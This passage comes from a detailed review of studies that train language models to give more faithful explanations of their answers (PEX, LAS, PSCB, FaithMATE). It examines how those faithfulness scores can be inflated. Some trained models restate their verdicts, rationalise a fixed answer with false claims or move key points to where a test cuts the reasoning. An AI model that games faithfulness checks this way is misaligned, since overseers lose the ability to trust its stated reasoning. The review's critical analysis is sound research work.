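| 99.9% | 79% | 1.3 − 6.9 = −5.6 |
| 99% | 27% | −1.0 − 4.6 = −5.6 |

The explanation in the top row fails and the one in the second row passes, although the model is far more confident in its answer with the first. The bottom two rows have the same score, which was also Mistral's average on hotel reviews before training. The model still favours its answer in one row but has switched to the opposite answer in the other.

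The study counted between 62% and 86% of explanations as "inconsistent" because they scored below zero, meaning that they made a classifier less sure of its answer. An explanation that supports both verdicts equally should score about zero. Fine-tuning had brought the classifiers to about 94% F1 (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses), which probably left little room for an explanation to raise their confidence. The share of explanations that led the model to prefer the opposite answer would be more informative than these percentages.

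Zhao and Daumé also describe scores above 2 as consistent, citing the statistician I. J. Good and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite 2 as Good's rule of thumb for which pieces of evidence are strong enough to show to a user. It wasn't meant as a pass mark for explanations. It is also a demanding threshold here, since a model that is 99% sure from the review alone would have to become 99.86% sure.

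### Training on the score

Zhao and Daumé chose the task of detecting fake reviews because it requires little outside knowledge but still gives a model something to explain. They used 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 2,000 product reviews from Amazon, each set half truthful and half deceptive. The models were Mistral (7 billion parameters), Yi-1.5 (9 billion) and Llama-2 (13 billion).

At first, Llama-2 and Mistral did little better than guessing, so Zhao and Daumé fine-tuned the models on the correct labels. They then asked each model to explain its answers, using a prompt that included an example explanation written by GPT-4.

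For every review in the training set, the model wrote 80 explanations of its own answer, half of them at a higher sampling temperature to make them more varied. Zhao and Daumé ranked the 80 by PEX and drew up to eight pairs for DPO, each with one explanation from the top of the ranking and one from the bottom. For hotel reviews, they used the top and bottom 10% and kept only pairs with one score above zero and one below. This left between 2,796 and 4,083 of a possible 7,680 pairs, depending on the model. For Amazon reviews, they used the top and bottom 5% and dropped the requirement that the scores fall on opposite sides of zero, because many explanations of "deceptive" answers had low scores. This gave 9,600 pairs for each model.

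The dependence on initial confidence matters much less here than for the headline percentages. Both explanations in a pair concern the same review and answer, so comparing their scores cancels out the log-odds from the review alone. DPO therefore favours the explanation that leaves the model more confident in its answer.

The score rewards whatever makes the model sure, including a restatement of the answer. Zhao and Daumé print two explanations from before training alongside the ones that replaced them. Both replacements open by restating the verdict, one with "The review is truthful for the following reasons", and neither original does. Two examples can't show how common this change was, but the score would reward it.

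The hotel example also shows why a higher score is hard to interpret. In its original explanation, Mistral calls recommending another hotel a "practical and often truthful element" of a review, a reason it copies almost word for word from the GPT-4 example in its prompt. The trained model drops this reason, an apparent improvement, but it also misquotes the guest, turning a complaint about the "view" into one about a "gift". The score rose from −2.7 to 2.0, and the formula does not penalise the misquotation.

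### Label leakage

An explanation that restates the verdict is a simple case of label leakage. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed a score that tries to correct for this. They trained a simulator to predict another model's answers from the question alone, the explanation alone, and both together. If the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone, the explanation leaks the answer.

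By this measure, explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time for a set of commonsense questions and about 97% for a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Hase and colleagues therefore don't treat leakage as a fault. To test whether explanations help the simulator beyond giving away the answer, they calculate how much explanations improve its accuracy, separately for those that leak and those that don't, and average the two results with equal weight.

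In this invented example, 80 of 100 explanations leak:

| Explanations | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that leak | 56 (70%) | 80 (100%) | 30 points |
| 20 that don't | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 points |
| All 100 | 68 (68%) | 90 (90%) | 22 points |

The unadjusted gain is 22 points, but leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is (30 − 10) ÷ 2 = 10 points. The explanations that don't leak mislead the simulator, but the unadjusted gain barely reflects this because there are so few of them. One model that Hase and colleagues tested had the same problem. With its explanations, the simulator predicted 93.7% of answers correctly on the sentence task, but LAS was −15.8.

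The adjustment also has weaknesses. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks, and that it can be high if all but one leak. When 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half of the score. The score also depends on the choice of simulator. On the sentence task, explanations written by people scored 4.3 with one simulator and −1.1 with another, although both figures are highly uncertain.

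Hase and colleagues also tried training on simulatability, five years before the PEX study. They rewarded explanations that helped the simulator when it had the question, and penalised those that gave away the answer on their own. Leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2% for one model on the commonsense questions with the more stable of their two training methods. But only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1 on the sentence task. PEX doesn't penalise leakage, so training could raise the PEX score more easily.

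### Taking the explanations away

Pruthi and colleagues deal with leakage by letting the student read explanations only while it learns. They compare this to applicants who study an admissions committee's past decisions. If the committee gives useful reasons, the applicants should become better at predicting its decisions on new applications, for which they have no reasons to read. The value of the explanations is the difference they make to this accuracy:

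value = agreement with the teacher after learning from answers and explanations − agreement after learning from answers alone

Their explanations were highlighted words rather than sentences, and included a deliberately useless kind as a control. This control highlighted the first words of a film review if the teacher's answer was positive and the next few words if it was negative. These highlights reveal the answer perfectly, so they would score very well on many tests in which the simulator can read them. In one experiment with 1,000 training reviews, they lowered a student's agreement with the teacher from 91.5% without highlights to 82.8%, while the best real method raised it to 93.9%.

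Zhao and Daumé adapted this test to written explanations:

1. The teacher, which is the model fine-tuned on correct labels, judges 10 or 20 reviews that it wasn't trained on.
2. The student, which starts as a copy of the same base model without that fine-tuning, learns to produce the teacher's answer followed by the explanation.
3. The student judges the test reviews without reading any explanations, by comparing the probabilities of the two answers.
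4. The F1 score measures its agreement with the teacher's answers, whether or not those are correct.

The Prediction-EXplanation study used few examples because a student with many can learn enough from the answers alone. The student has to predict the label-tuned teacher's answers, while DPO trains a copy of that teacher to write explanations. Because the answers stay fixed, drift can't account for a gain. But the model that writes the trained explanations isn't quite the model that gave the answers.

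### What the students learned

The table shows the average PEX score before and after training, and the students' average F1 scores. Zhao and Daumé call the original explanations "SFT", which here refers to fine-tuning on the correct labels. They didn't fine-tune any model to imitate high-scoring explanations.

| Dataset and teacher | PEX, before → after | F1, answers only | F1, original explanations | F1, trained explanations | Gain from training |
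|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripAdvisor, Mistral | −5.6 → −0.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 3.6 |
| TripAdvisor, Llama-2 | −3.9 → 2.7 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 | 5.1 |
| TripAdvisor, Yi-1.5 | 1.3 → 5.1 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 | 4.9 |
| Amazon, Mistral | −6.5 → −3.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 1.5 |
| Amazon, Llama-2 | −4.4 → −1.8 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 | 2.4 |
| Amazon, Yi-1.5 | −1.7 → 0.1 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 | 9.7 |

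Training raised PEX by 1.8 to 6.6 points, which Zhao and Daumé also report as an improvement of 43% to 292%. Each percentage is the change divided by the size of the starting average, so it mostly reflects how close that average was to zero. Yi-1.5 improved by 292% on hotel reviews because it started at 1.3. Llama-2 gained more points on the same reviews, but its improvement was 169%.

After training, Mistral's explanations still averaged below zero on both datasets. Zhao and Daumé attribute this to the training samples, since even the highest-scoring explanation for each hotel review averaged −2.1. But the trained model averaged −0.5, so the samples evidently didn't set a firm limit on its scores.

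The students' gains from the trained explanations ranged from 1.5 to 9.7 F1 points, and all six were statistically significant. The results are less consistent when 10 and 20 examples are considered separately. Here, ± marks a 95% confidence interval across five training runs of the student.

| Dataset and teacher | Examples | Answers only | Original explanations | Trained explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
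| TripAdvisor, Mistral | 10 | 44.0 ± 7.8 | 64.2 ± 1.8 | 69.1 ± 1.2 |
| | 20 | 66.9 ± 1.5 | 68.1 ± 0.2 | 70.4 ± 1.0 |
| TripAdvisor, Llama-2 | 10 | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 56.0 ± 4.0 | 61.4 ± 0.9 |
| | 20 | 64.2 ± 1.4 | 60.6 ± 2.2 | 65.3 ± 2.9 |
| TripAdvisor, Yi-1.5 | 10 | 62.4 ± 0.0 | 66.5 ± 0.0 | 69.3 ± 0.1 |
| | 20 | 63.6 ± 0.0 | 65.4 ± 0.7 | 72.5 ± 0.1 |
| Amazon, Mistral | 10 | 78.9 ± 0.8 | 83.6 ± 0.4 | 84.0 ± 0.5 |
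| | 20 | 87.4 ± 0.4 | 86.8 ± 0.3 | 89.3 ± 0.7 |
| Amazon, Llama-2 | 10 | 85.0 ± 1.5 | 85.6 ± 2.8 | 89.9 ± 1.6 |
| | 20 | 92.2 ± 0.9 | 92.8 ± 1.8 | 93.2 ± 1.0 |
| Amazon, Yi-1.5 | 10 | 53.8 ± 11.7 | 68.0 ± 11.8 | 81.9 ± 8.1 |
| | 20 | 81.8 ± 1.8 | 82.9 ± 2.7 | 88.4 ± 3.1 |

Students did better with the trained explanations than with the originals in all 12 rows, which is good evidence that the trained ones taught them more. In two rows the difference was only 0.4 points. With 20 hotel reviews, the student did worse with Llama-2's original explanations than with answers alone, and only 1.1 points better with the trained ones than with answers alone. So part of the improvement from training in that case came from the explanations no longer hurting the student.

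The hotel scores are also low in absolute terms. If F1 was computed for one of the two labels, as it often is, a student that gave every review that label would score about 67 on evenly split data. Most of the hotel students scored below that.

### The unusual result for Yi-1.5

Larger rises in PEX did not always come with larger gains for students. On Amazon reviews, Yi-1.5 had the smallest rise in PEX of all (1.8 points) and by far the largest gain in F1 (9.7 points). One might expect the two to increase together if more consistent explanations are more faithful and the student test measures faithfulness. Zhao and Daumé suggest that the level of PEX matters, since Yi-1.5's explanations had a higher average PEX than those of the other two models.

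This fits the Amazon results but not the hotel results. Yi-1.5's trained explanations averaged highest on hotel reviews, at 5.1, but the gain there was about half as large as on Amazon and slightly smaller than Llama-2's. Yi-1.5's original explanations also scored higher than the other models', so high scores don't explain why training on PEX added so much.

A simpler explanation is that Yi-1.5's student had more room to improve. With 10 Amazon reviews and no explanations, it scored 53.8, while the other two students scored 78.9 and 85.0. After learning from the trained model's explanations, it averaged 85.2, the same as Mistral's student with explanations from before training. The 10-example results also varied a lot between runs, and with 20 examples the gain was a more typical 5.5 points.

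The correlation between the rise in PEX and the gain in F1 is about −0.2 across all six combinations, but about 0.8 without Yi-1.5 on Amazon. Six data points are too few to show whether explanations that gain more on PEX also help students more.

### Learning the teacher or learning the task

Zhao and Daumé interpret the gains as improved faithfulness, assuming that more faithful explanations make it easier for an observer to predict the model. The students weren't given explanations at test time, so label leakage can't have caused the gains, but the students could simply have become better at spotting fake reviews.

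If the teachers were about as accurate on the test reviews as on the validation set, they got roughly 19 of the 320 hotel reviews and 28 of the 400 Amazon reviews wrong. A student that recognised every fake review but knew nothing about its teacher would then agree with the teacher 93% or 94% of the time, about as often as the best student in the study and far more often than most. Yi-1.5's gain of 9.7 points on Amazon is roughly 39 reviews, more than its teacher's likely total of errors. Much of that gain must therefore come from reviews that the teacher judged correctly, where any student that gives the right answer also agrees with the teacher.

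Learning the task and learning about the teacher partly overlap. A faithful explanation of an accurate classifier would describe a method that works, which a student could use to detect fake reviews. But sound general advice, such as to distrust reviews that lack detail, would help the student just as much even if the teacher had reached its answers in some other way.

Students can also learn a lot without explanations. The student scored 92.2 after seeing 20 of Llama-2's answers to Amazon reviews and nothing else. Mayne and colleagues similarly observe that simulators can learn a lot from a model's inputs and outputs alone.

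Pruthi and colleagues foresaw this confusion when they ran their test with people. Their teacher classified 93.5% of film reviews correctly, so crowdworkers could have scored well by judging the reviews themselves and ignoring the teacher. To prevent this, the researchers selected reviews so that the teacher was wrong on half of them. Thirty workers then studied 40 reviews with highlighted words and predicted the teacher's answers to 20 more. Those who had seen randomly chosen highlights were right 75% of the time, compared with 68% and 69% for two real explanation methods. None of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment therefore found no sign that real explanations helped, but it was too small to rule out a benefit. The automated tests by Pruthi and colleagues, like Zhao and Daumé's, kept the teacher's natural error rate.

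### Controls that would separate the two

The most direct control is to score students only on the teacher's errors. On those examples, a student that knows the task tends to disagree with the teacher, so better agreement is much stronger evidence that the student has learned something about the teacher. However, the teacher makes too few errors for a precise test. With 19 hotel reviews, a single prediction changes the result by about five percentage points, so the test would need more reviews or a less accurate teacher.

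Models may also explain their wrong answers differently from their correct ones. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, used simple word-based classifiers to identify evidence for and against a label, then compared that evidence with DeepSeek-R1's explanations. Explanations of wrong answers mentioned substantially more of the contradicting evidence than explanations of correct answers did. The study measures agreement with an outside classifier, not faithfulness, but it is a reason to report errors separately, because correct answers are far more numerous and dominate any average.

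A second control keeps the teacher's answers but takes the explanations from another model. For example, Yi-1.5 could explain Llama-2's answers. If these explanations help the student as much as the teacher's own, the benefit doesn't depend on information available only to the teacher. Self-explanations had a small advantage in Mayne and colleagues' work, which suggests that another model's explanations might provide most of the benefit.

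Shuffling the words in the explanations would show how much the students' results depend on what the explanations state. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained small student models on correct answers followed by a larger model's reasoning, the same order that Zhao and Daumé used. They then trained the students again with the words of each piece of reasoning in random order. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-2's accuracy was 63.1% when trained on answers alone, 70.9% with intact reasoning and 69.6% with scrambled reasoning. Across three students and three datasets, scrambled reasoning preserved between 63% and 99% of the improvement from intact reasoning.

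Wadhwa and colleagues also found that a few key words linking the question to the answer were enough to match the full reasoning. PEX training might therefore have helped students by adding more words that distinguish truthful from deceptive reviews. A good result with scrambled text would show that the student test can't separate a coherent account of a decision from a list of relevant words. It wouldn't prove the explanations unfaithful, because those words could still reflect the teacher's real grounds. Another shuffle would swap whole explanations between reviews that received the same answer. If the gain remained, it couldn't depend on the match between an explanation and its own review.

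Another gap is that Zhao and Daumé compare the model trained with DPO on PEX to one with no explanation training, so some of the gain could come from changes in style or length that DPO would have produced with other pairs. Training a copy on pairs whose preferred explanation is chosen at random would test this. Pruthi and colleagues kept the amount of highlighted text equal across methods for a similar reason, but Zhao and Daumé don't report how long the explanations were before and after training.

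The result might also not hold on other tests of faithfulness, which often disagree with each other. No replication of the PEX study appears to have been published by December 2026. But Zhao and Daumé have released their code, and most of these controls require only training new student models, which took them one to two hours each.

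## Tests with scores that were not trained on

Zhao and Daumé checked their trained explanations with a single held-out test. Other researchers train a model on one automatic score and then measure several others. A real gain in faithfulness should raise all the scores, while a trick that inflates one score is less likely to inflate another built on a different principle. This argument assumes that the other scores measure faithfulness and that they don't share the first score's weaknesses. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

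### Training on attribution agreement

Admoni and colleagues built the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank (PSCB), a collection of over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The questions come from four multiple-choice sets. Their score checks whether the same words of the question matter for the answer and for the explanation, and they calculated the attributions in two ways:

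- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) runs the model on 500 versions of the question with random words blanked out. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the probability of the original output from which words remain. A word's weight in the formula is its attribution.
- Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG) moves from a blank input to the real question in 25 steps. At each step it calculates how sensitive the output's probability is to each word, and then it adds up the results.

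They then measured agreement as the Spearman correlation between the words' ranking for the answer and their ranking for the explanation:

agreement = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (m × (m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words. The formula doesn't use the wording of the explanation, and the published scores are multiplied by 100. For a question about what makes sails fill, the smaller model chose "windy". Its best explanation, that wind fills sails, scored 25, and its worst, which was mostly about calm seas, scored 8.

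Admoni and colleagues trained the models with DPO on the best and worst of five explanations for each question. With LIME, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 18.2 to 20.6 on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, and from 12.0 to 14.9 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They mostly report relative gains, which look much larger. On ARC-Easy, the score for the worst of five explanations rose from −1.9 to 1.8, which they report as a 92.6% improvement. The untrained model's best explanation out of five averaged 31.3 on ECQA, so choosing among samples raised agreement far more than training did.

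They also tried SFT on the best explanations alone, using ECQA and the larger model, and the average fell from 18.2 to 10.7. They conclude that training must include the contrast between good and bad explanations. But the drop is odd, because the model had written these explanations itself and they had the highest scores, so imitating them should have done little harm. Perhaps fine-tuning can shift attributions a lot regardless of which texts it uses. DPO on randomly ordered pairs would test this, but neither this study nor the PEX study included that control.

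The gains almost disappeared in another model family. For Qwen2.5-7B on ECQA, the worst explanation's score rose from 10.83 to 10.87 and the best explanation's from 36.98 to 37.02, while the median fell from 24.16 to 23.24. The fall in the median is over 20 times as large as either rise, although Admoni and colleagues describe the result as the same pattern on a smaller scale.

### Better explanations or different answers?

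In one part of the study, Admoni and colleagues separated changes in the explanations from changes in the answers. They call the model that answers the question the "decider" and the model that explains the answer the "explainer". They tested the original model in both roles, the original decider with a tuned explainer, and the tuned model in both roles.

| Questions, model and attribution method | Neither tuned | Only explainer tuned | Both tuned |
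|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, 8B, LIME | 18.2 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| ECQA, 3B, LIME | 22.5 | 22.7 | 24.7 |
| ARC-Easy, 8B, LIME | 12.0 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| ARC-Easy, 3B, LIME | 20.7 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| ECQA, 8B, LIG | 42.5 | 42.7 | 43.7 |
| ECQA, 3B, LIG | 36.7 | 37.2 | 41.9 |
| ARC-Easy, 8B, LIG | 45.6 | 46.8 | 47.1 |
| ARC-Easy, 3B, LIG | 43.2 | 44.0 | 46.2 |

When only the explainer is tuned, the answers still come from the original model, so changed answers can't account for a gain. The larger model made most of its gain this way in three of four cases, but the smaller model didn't. On ECQA with LIME, tuning only the explainer raised the smaller model's average by 0.1 points, and tuning the decider as well added another 2.1.

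In those cases, most of the gain depended on changes in how the model answered. Accuracy moved by at most 1.5% in relative terms, so the tuned model may have given mostly the same answers while relying on different words. Its explanations might then fit its own answers better without fitting the original model's answers much better.

Even a gain from the explainer alone doesn't show that the text improved, because the tuned model might rely on different words while writing much the same explanation. Three graduate students rated 80 explanations for plausibility, and the average was 2.92 out of 3 before training and 2.88 after. The ratings were only a check that the explanations still read well, but they show no visible gain in quality to match the change in score. Computing the original model's attributions on the new texts would show whether the wording mattered.

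### New questions and new attribution methods

The gains carried over to new questions. Admoni and colleagues trained on ECQA or ARC-Easy and tested on CODAH and ARC-Challenge, using LIME throughout. With the tuned model in both roles, the average rose in all eight comparisons, by 1.5 to 2.6 points. With the original decider, the changes ranged from −1.2 to +2.1 points. Accuracy fell in some cases, such as from 81.3% to 77.7% for the larger model on CODAH after training on ECQA.

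The gains did not carry over to an attribution method that was not used in training. When Admoni and colleagues trained models on LIG and scored them with LIME, the average score changed by between −0.5 and +0.4 points, with uncertainties of about 0.5. They report that gains were also largely limited to the training method when they trained on LIME and scored with LIG, and when they tested a third method based on Shapley values. They conclude that each method captures a different notion of word importance.

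The researchers argue that training did not exploit quirks of one method. Their evidence is cosine similarity, which compares the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. It rose by up to 92.8% even though they didn't train on it, and they argue that exploiting noise would have made it worse.

The rise in cosine similarity under DPO makes it less likely that the training merely exploited the ranking step, because cosine similarity doesn't automatically follow the Spearman score. With SFT on ECQA, cosine similarity rose slightly while the Spearman score fell sharply. But both measures use the same LIME attributions. If LIME overstates the influence of certain words on everything the model writes, a model that relies on those words will score better on both. LIME also uses texts with words blanked out, which are as unlike normal input as the ones that let Hsia and colleagues game two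 benchmarks.

The cosine gains are also weak evidence about the explanations. The 92.8% gain is a rise from 1.1 to 2.1 on the 100-point scale. With LIME, nearly all the increase in average cosine similarity appeared only when the decider was tuned too. For the larger model on ECQA, the average rose from 8.05 to 8.10 with only the explainer tuned, and to 9.72 with both tuned.

### Six measures for chains of thought

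Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of measures in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Their framework, FaithMATE, trains a model on one measure of how faithful its chain of thought is, then evaluates it on that measure and five others. They used Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on two sets of multiple-choice questions: OpenBookQA, which tests school science and supplies a relevant fact, and LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning. They sampled 40 chains of thought per question, then trained on the highest-scoring one with SFT, or on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones with DPO.

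Four of the measures are corruption tests from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Each changes the chain of thought and checks what happens to the answer:

- Early Answering cuts off part of the reasoning, here a third.
- Adding Mistake inserts an error. Here, a helper model replaces a word with its opposite.
- Filler Token replaces the whole chain of thought with dots.
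- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning.

The first three assume that if the answer depends on the reasoning, damaging the reasoning should make the answer less probable:

score = probability of the answer with the original reasoning − probability with the damaged reasoning

If the probability falls from 90% to 60%, the score is 0.3. For paraphrasing, by contrast, scores closer to zero are better, because harmless rewording should not change the answer. The study's paraphrasing scores are mostly slightly negative.

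Small design choices can affect the results of these tests. For instance, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single set of three dots as filler because of earlier evidence that repeated dots give less reliable measurements.

The fifth measure is CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank developed. Like the PSCB score, it compares the input's contributions to the answer and to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, which estimate a word's contribution by adding it to many different subsets of the other words and averaging the change in the model's prediction. For an output of several words, the calculation has three steps:

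1. For each output word, divide every input word's Shapley value by the sum of the absolute values, so that long and short outputs are comparable.
2. Average these ratios over all the words in the output.
3. Take the cosine similarity between the averages for the answer and those for the explanation. The result lies between −1 and 1.

The sixth measure changes the model instead of the text. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea behind it. Researchers train a copy of the model to assign lower probability to the content words of one reasoning step, while keeping its predictions on other text close to the original model's. They then check whether the copy answers the question differently. Sun and colleagues repeat this for every step, and the score is the share of steps for which the answer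 changes. They call this "parametric" faithfulness, because it alters the model's parameters, and call the other five measures "contextual".

Unlearning gets closer to the model's internals than the corruption tests do. If erasing a fact changes the answer, the answer depended on that fact, but the model might still have used it without going through the written reasoning. Tutek and colleagues also found that the steps unlearning identifies as important don't match well with the steps people find plausible. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a faithful explanation need not be plausible.

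Scoring one example took 0.04 seconds with Early Answering, five minutes with CC-SHAP and 20 minutes with unlearning. Because CC-SHAP was slow, Sun and colleagues used it only for evaluation.

### Which gains carried over

Training usually raised the score it targeted. DPO did so in 29 of 30 cases and SFT in 26, so SFT doesn't always fail as badly as it did for Admoni and colleagues. The table shows changes on OpenBookQA, multiplied by 100 and averaged across the three models and both training methods. Rows are training targets and columns are measures.

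| Trained on | Early Answering | Adding Mistake | Filler Token | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 2.94 | −0.44 | 1.95 | −0.24 | 2.83 | 3.25 |
| Adding Mistake | 2.27 | 3.61 | 1.32 | −1.94 | 2.67 | 1.01 |
| Filler Token | 2.97 | 1.07 | 1.81 | −0.25 | 1.17 | 3.99 |
| Paraphrasing | 2.28 | −0.52 | 1.99 | 0.90 | 3.33 | 2.14 |
| Unlearning | 2.23 | 0.29 | 2.03 | −1.88 | 2.00 | 4.83 |

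Most of the changes were positive but small. Training on one corruption test raised the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Training on corruption tests raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases across both datasets. Training on the unlearning score raised the contextual measures in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more reliable training target.

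The difference between the two directions is less clear than it looks from these counts. The count of 23 out of 25 leaves out Llama with SFT on LogiQA, whose results Sun and colleagues considered exceptionally poor. Only one of its five measures rose, by 0.0001. Including it gives 24 out of 30, the same as on OpenBookQA. The rate across both datasets is then 80%, slightly below the 83% for transfer from the corruption tests to unlearning.

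The number of positive results is also weak evidence. If 72 results were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, 45 or more would be positive about 2% of the time. But these results are not independent, because they come from 24 trained models built on three base models, and every comparison for a given base model uses the same starting scores. A starting score that was low by chance would make a gain more likely in every comparison that uses it. The failures also cluster, with five of the eight failed transfers from corruption tests to unlearning involving Gemma on LogiQA.

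Sun and colleagues calculated bootstrap intervals for two combinations, Gemma on LogiQA and Llama on OpenBookQA. They drew 1,000 random samples from 500 test questions, with replacement, and recalculated each average change. In both combinations, 43 of 50 intervals excluded zero, which they describe as showing robust transfer. However, some of those intervals lie entirely below zero, and some of the 50 concern the training target itself. Leaving out the targets gives this breakdown:

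| Transfers to other measures | Clear rise | Clear fall | Interval includes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma on LogiQA | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| Llama on OpenBookQA | 27 | 6 | 7 |

For Gemma, training on corruption tests clearly lowered the unlearning score in five of eight cases and clearly raised it in two. For Llama, it clearly raised the score in seven of eight. The main result therefore depends heavily on the model and the questions. The intervals reflect only the choice of test questions, not how the results might vary if the same model were trained again. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun's doctoral thesis, reprints the study and its intervals, so it isn't an independent replication.

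### The conflict between Adding Mistake and Paraphrasing

Training on Adding Mistake lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, including all six on OpenBookQA. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two tests conflict, because a model does well on Adding Mistake if changes to its reasoning affect its answer, and well on Paraphrasing if they don't. They checked ten paraphrases from cases where the score had dropped and found that they generally kept the original meaning, so poor paraphrasing doesn't seem to be the cause.

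A faithful chain of thought should pass both tests. If the answer follows from the reasoning, an error in the reasoning should affect the answer, but rewording it shouldn't. If the score on the error test rises and the score on the rewording test falls, the model may just have become more sensitive to any change in the text.

Sun and colleagues found a similar result when they merged two trained models by adding their weight changes together, without further training. For Llama on OpenBookQA, merging the model trained on Early Answering with the one trained on Filler Token raised the Early Answering score from 0.12 to 0.38 and the Filler Token score from 0.15 to 0.38. These gains were far larger than either model's alone, but the Paraphrasing score worsened from −0.022 to −0.040.

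### What the improved reasoning looks like

For Qwen models trained with DPO on OpenBookQA, Sun and colleagues read the 20 examples with the largest gains on each corruption test. These 80 entries covered only 27 questions, 15 of which were in the top 20 for more than one test.

Scores on several tests often rose because the reasoning fitted the answer better. One question was about decaying vegetation, which helps form fossil fuels. In the original reasoning, the model wrote that petrol has no specific connection to decaying vegetation, but it still chose the option about petrol engines. In the new reasoning, it made the connection, which supported the answer better, and the Early Answering score rose from −0.14 to 0.99.

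Training can make a model's explanation support its answer better without making the answer correct. When asked which wheel would stop a car quickest, the original model gave an argument for dry brake pads but answered wet ones. The trained model also answered wet pads, but now supported that answer with the false claim that water increases friction. Its Early Answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. Although the argument now matches the answer, the model may have reached the answer first and generated the argument to fit it.

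Other gains are less clearly improvements. One question asked what shows that fur colour is inherited, and the correct option was that kittens look like their parents. The original reasoning explained inheritance before going through the options, and scored 0.00 on Early Answering. The new version discussed the options first and scored 0.96. Sun and colleagues interpret this as less rationalising after the fact, though they say the original wasn't logically wrong. A model can raise this score by putting the decisive point late in its reasoning, where the test cuts it off.

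Eight questions appeared in the top 20 only for Adding Mistake. Their answers were right before and after training, but the average chain of thought shrank from 899 to 730 characters. The shortening might have removed padding, but it also means a single wrong word makes up more of the text. The largest unlearning gains overlapped little with those on the corruption tests and often came with only modest changes in wording. These are all extreme cases, so they can't show how common each kind of change was.

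### From one style of explanation to another

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, looked at transfer between explanation styles instead of between scores. They used Tulu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to classify the sentiment of social media posts, the topics of news headlines, and whether one sentence follows from another. A model could explain its answer in three ways. For the post "I hate waking up early", classified as negative, these would be:

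- Attribution: name the most important word ("hate").
- Redaction: repeat the post with that word blacked out.
- Counterfactual: change one word so that the answer flips, such as "hate" to "love".

To make training examples, the researchers removed each word in turn and found the word whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's answer. They then built an explanation in each style from that word. To test an explanation, they applied the edit it implied and ran the model again. The explanation passed if the answer changed.

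This test closely resembles the procedure that produced the training examples, so a gain within one style is unsurprising. On sentiment, the 13-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for attribution, from 11.0% to 20.4% for redaction and from 30.3% to 59.5% for counterfactuals. Across both models and all three tasks, 15 of 18 rates rose. These rates have a low ceiling. In a sample of 1,000 posts, removing the most influential word changed the larger model's answer only 30.4% of the time, and with two possible labels, removing any other single word could not change it more often.

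As a control, Doi and colleagues trained the same models on the correct labels instead of explanations. This mostly left the pass rates about the same or lowered them, so extra training on the task doesn't explain the gains.

A change in the classifier might still explain this result. Attribution training lowered accuracy on news topics from 75.0% to 53.2% for the smaller model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the larger one, although Doi and colleagues state that accuracy didn't drop significantly. If a trained model is less sure of its answers, removing almost any word will change them more often. Removing random words from the same texts would show how much this matters, but Doi and colleagues don't report that comparison.

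There were signs of transfer. A model trained to name important words in posts also did better on the other two tasks, by 7.2 and 4.4 percentage points, but models trained on redaction or counterfactuals struggled on new tasks. On sentiment, a model trained to name important words also passed more often when it had to redact or rewrite the post.

Some of the evidence for transfer between styles rests on very few explanations, because Doi and colleagues excluded those that broke the format rules. After the larger model trained on attribution, only 175 of its redactions of about 5,000 test posts were usable, and only one of its redactions of news headlines was. The untrained model had 1,291 usable redactions of posts, so the comparison between the two is also uneven. The results are more reliable where models trained on other styles had to name a word, because over 3,000 explanations remained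 in every case.

To check whether the models had learned a fixed trick, Doi and colleagues listed the words that appeared most often in successful explanations. They included "not" and "hate" for posts, and "Iraq" and "Google" for headlines. The models had clearly adapted to the task. But a person would also guess these words without knowing anything about the models, so the list can't show whether the explanations drew on knowledge of the models' own behaviour or of what usually matters.

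### How to interpret failed and successful transfer

If training improves the score used in training but not a second score, the model may have learned to raise the first without giving more faithful explanations, or the two scores may never have measured the same thing. The first possibility is more likely if the two scores ranked explanations similarly before training but not afterward.

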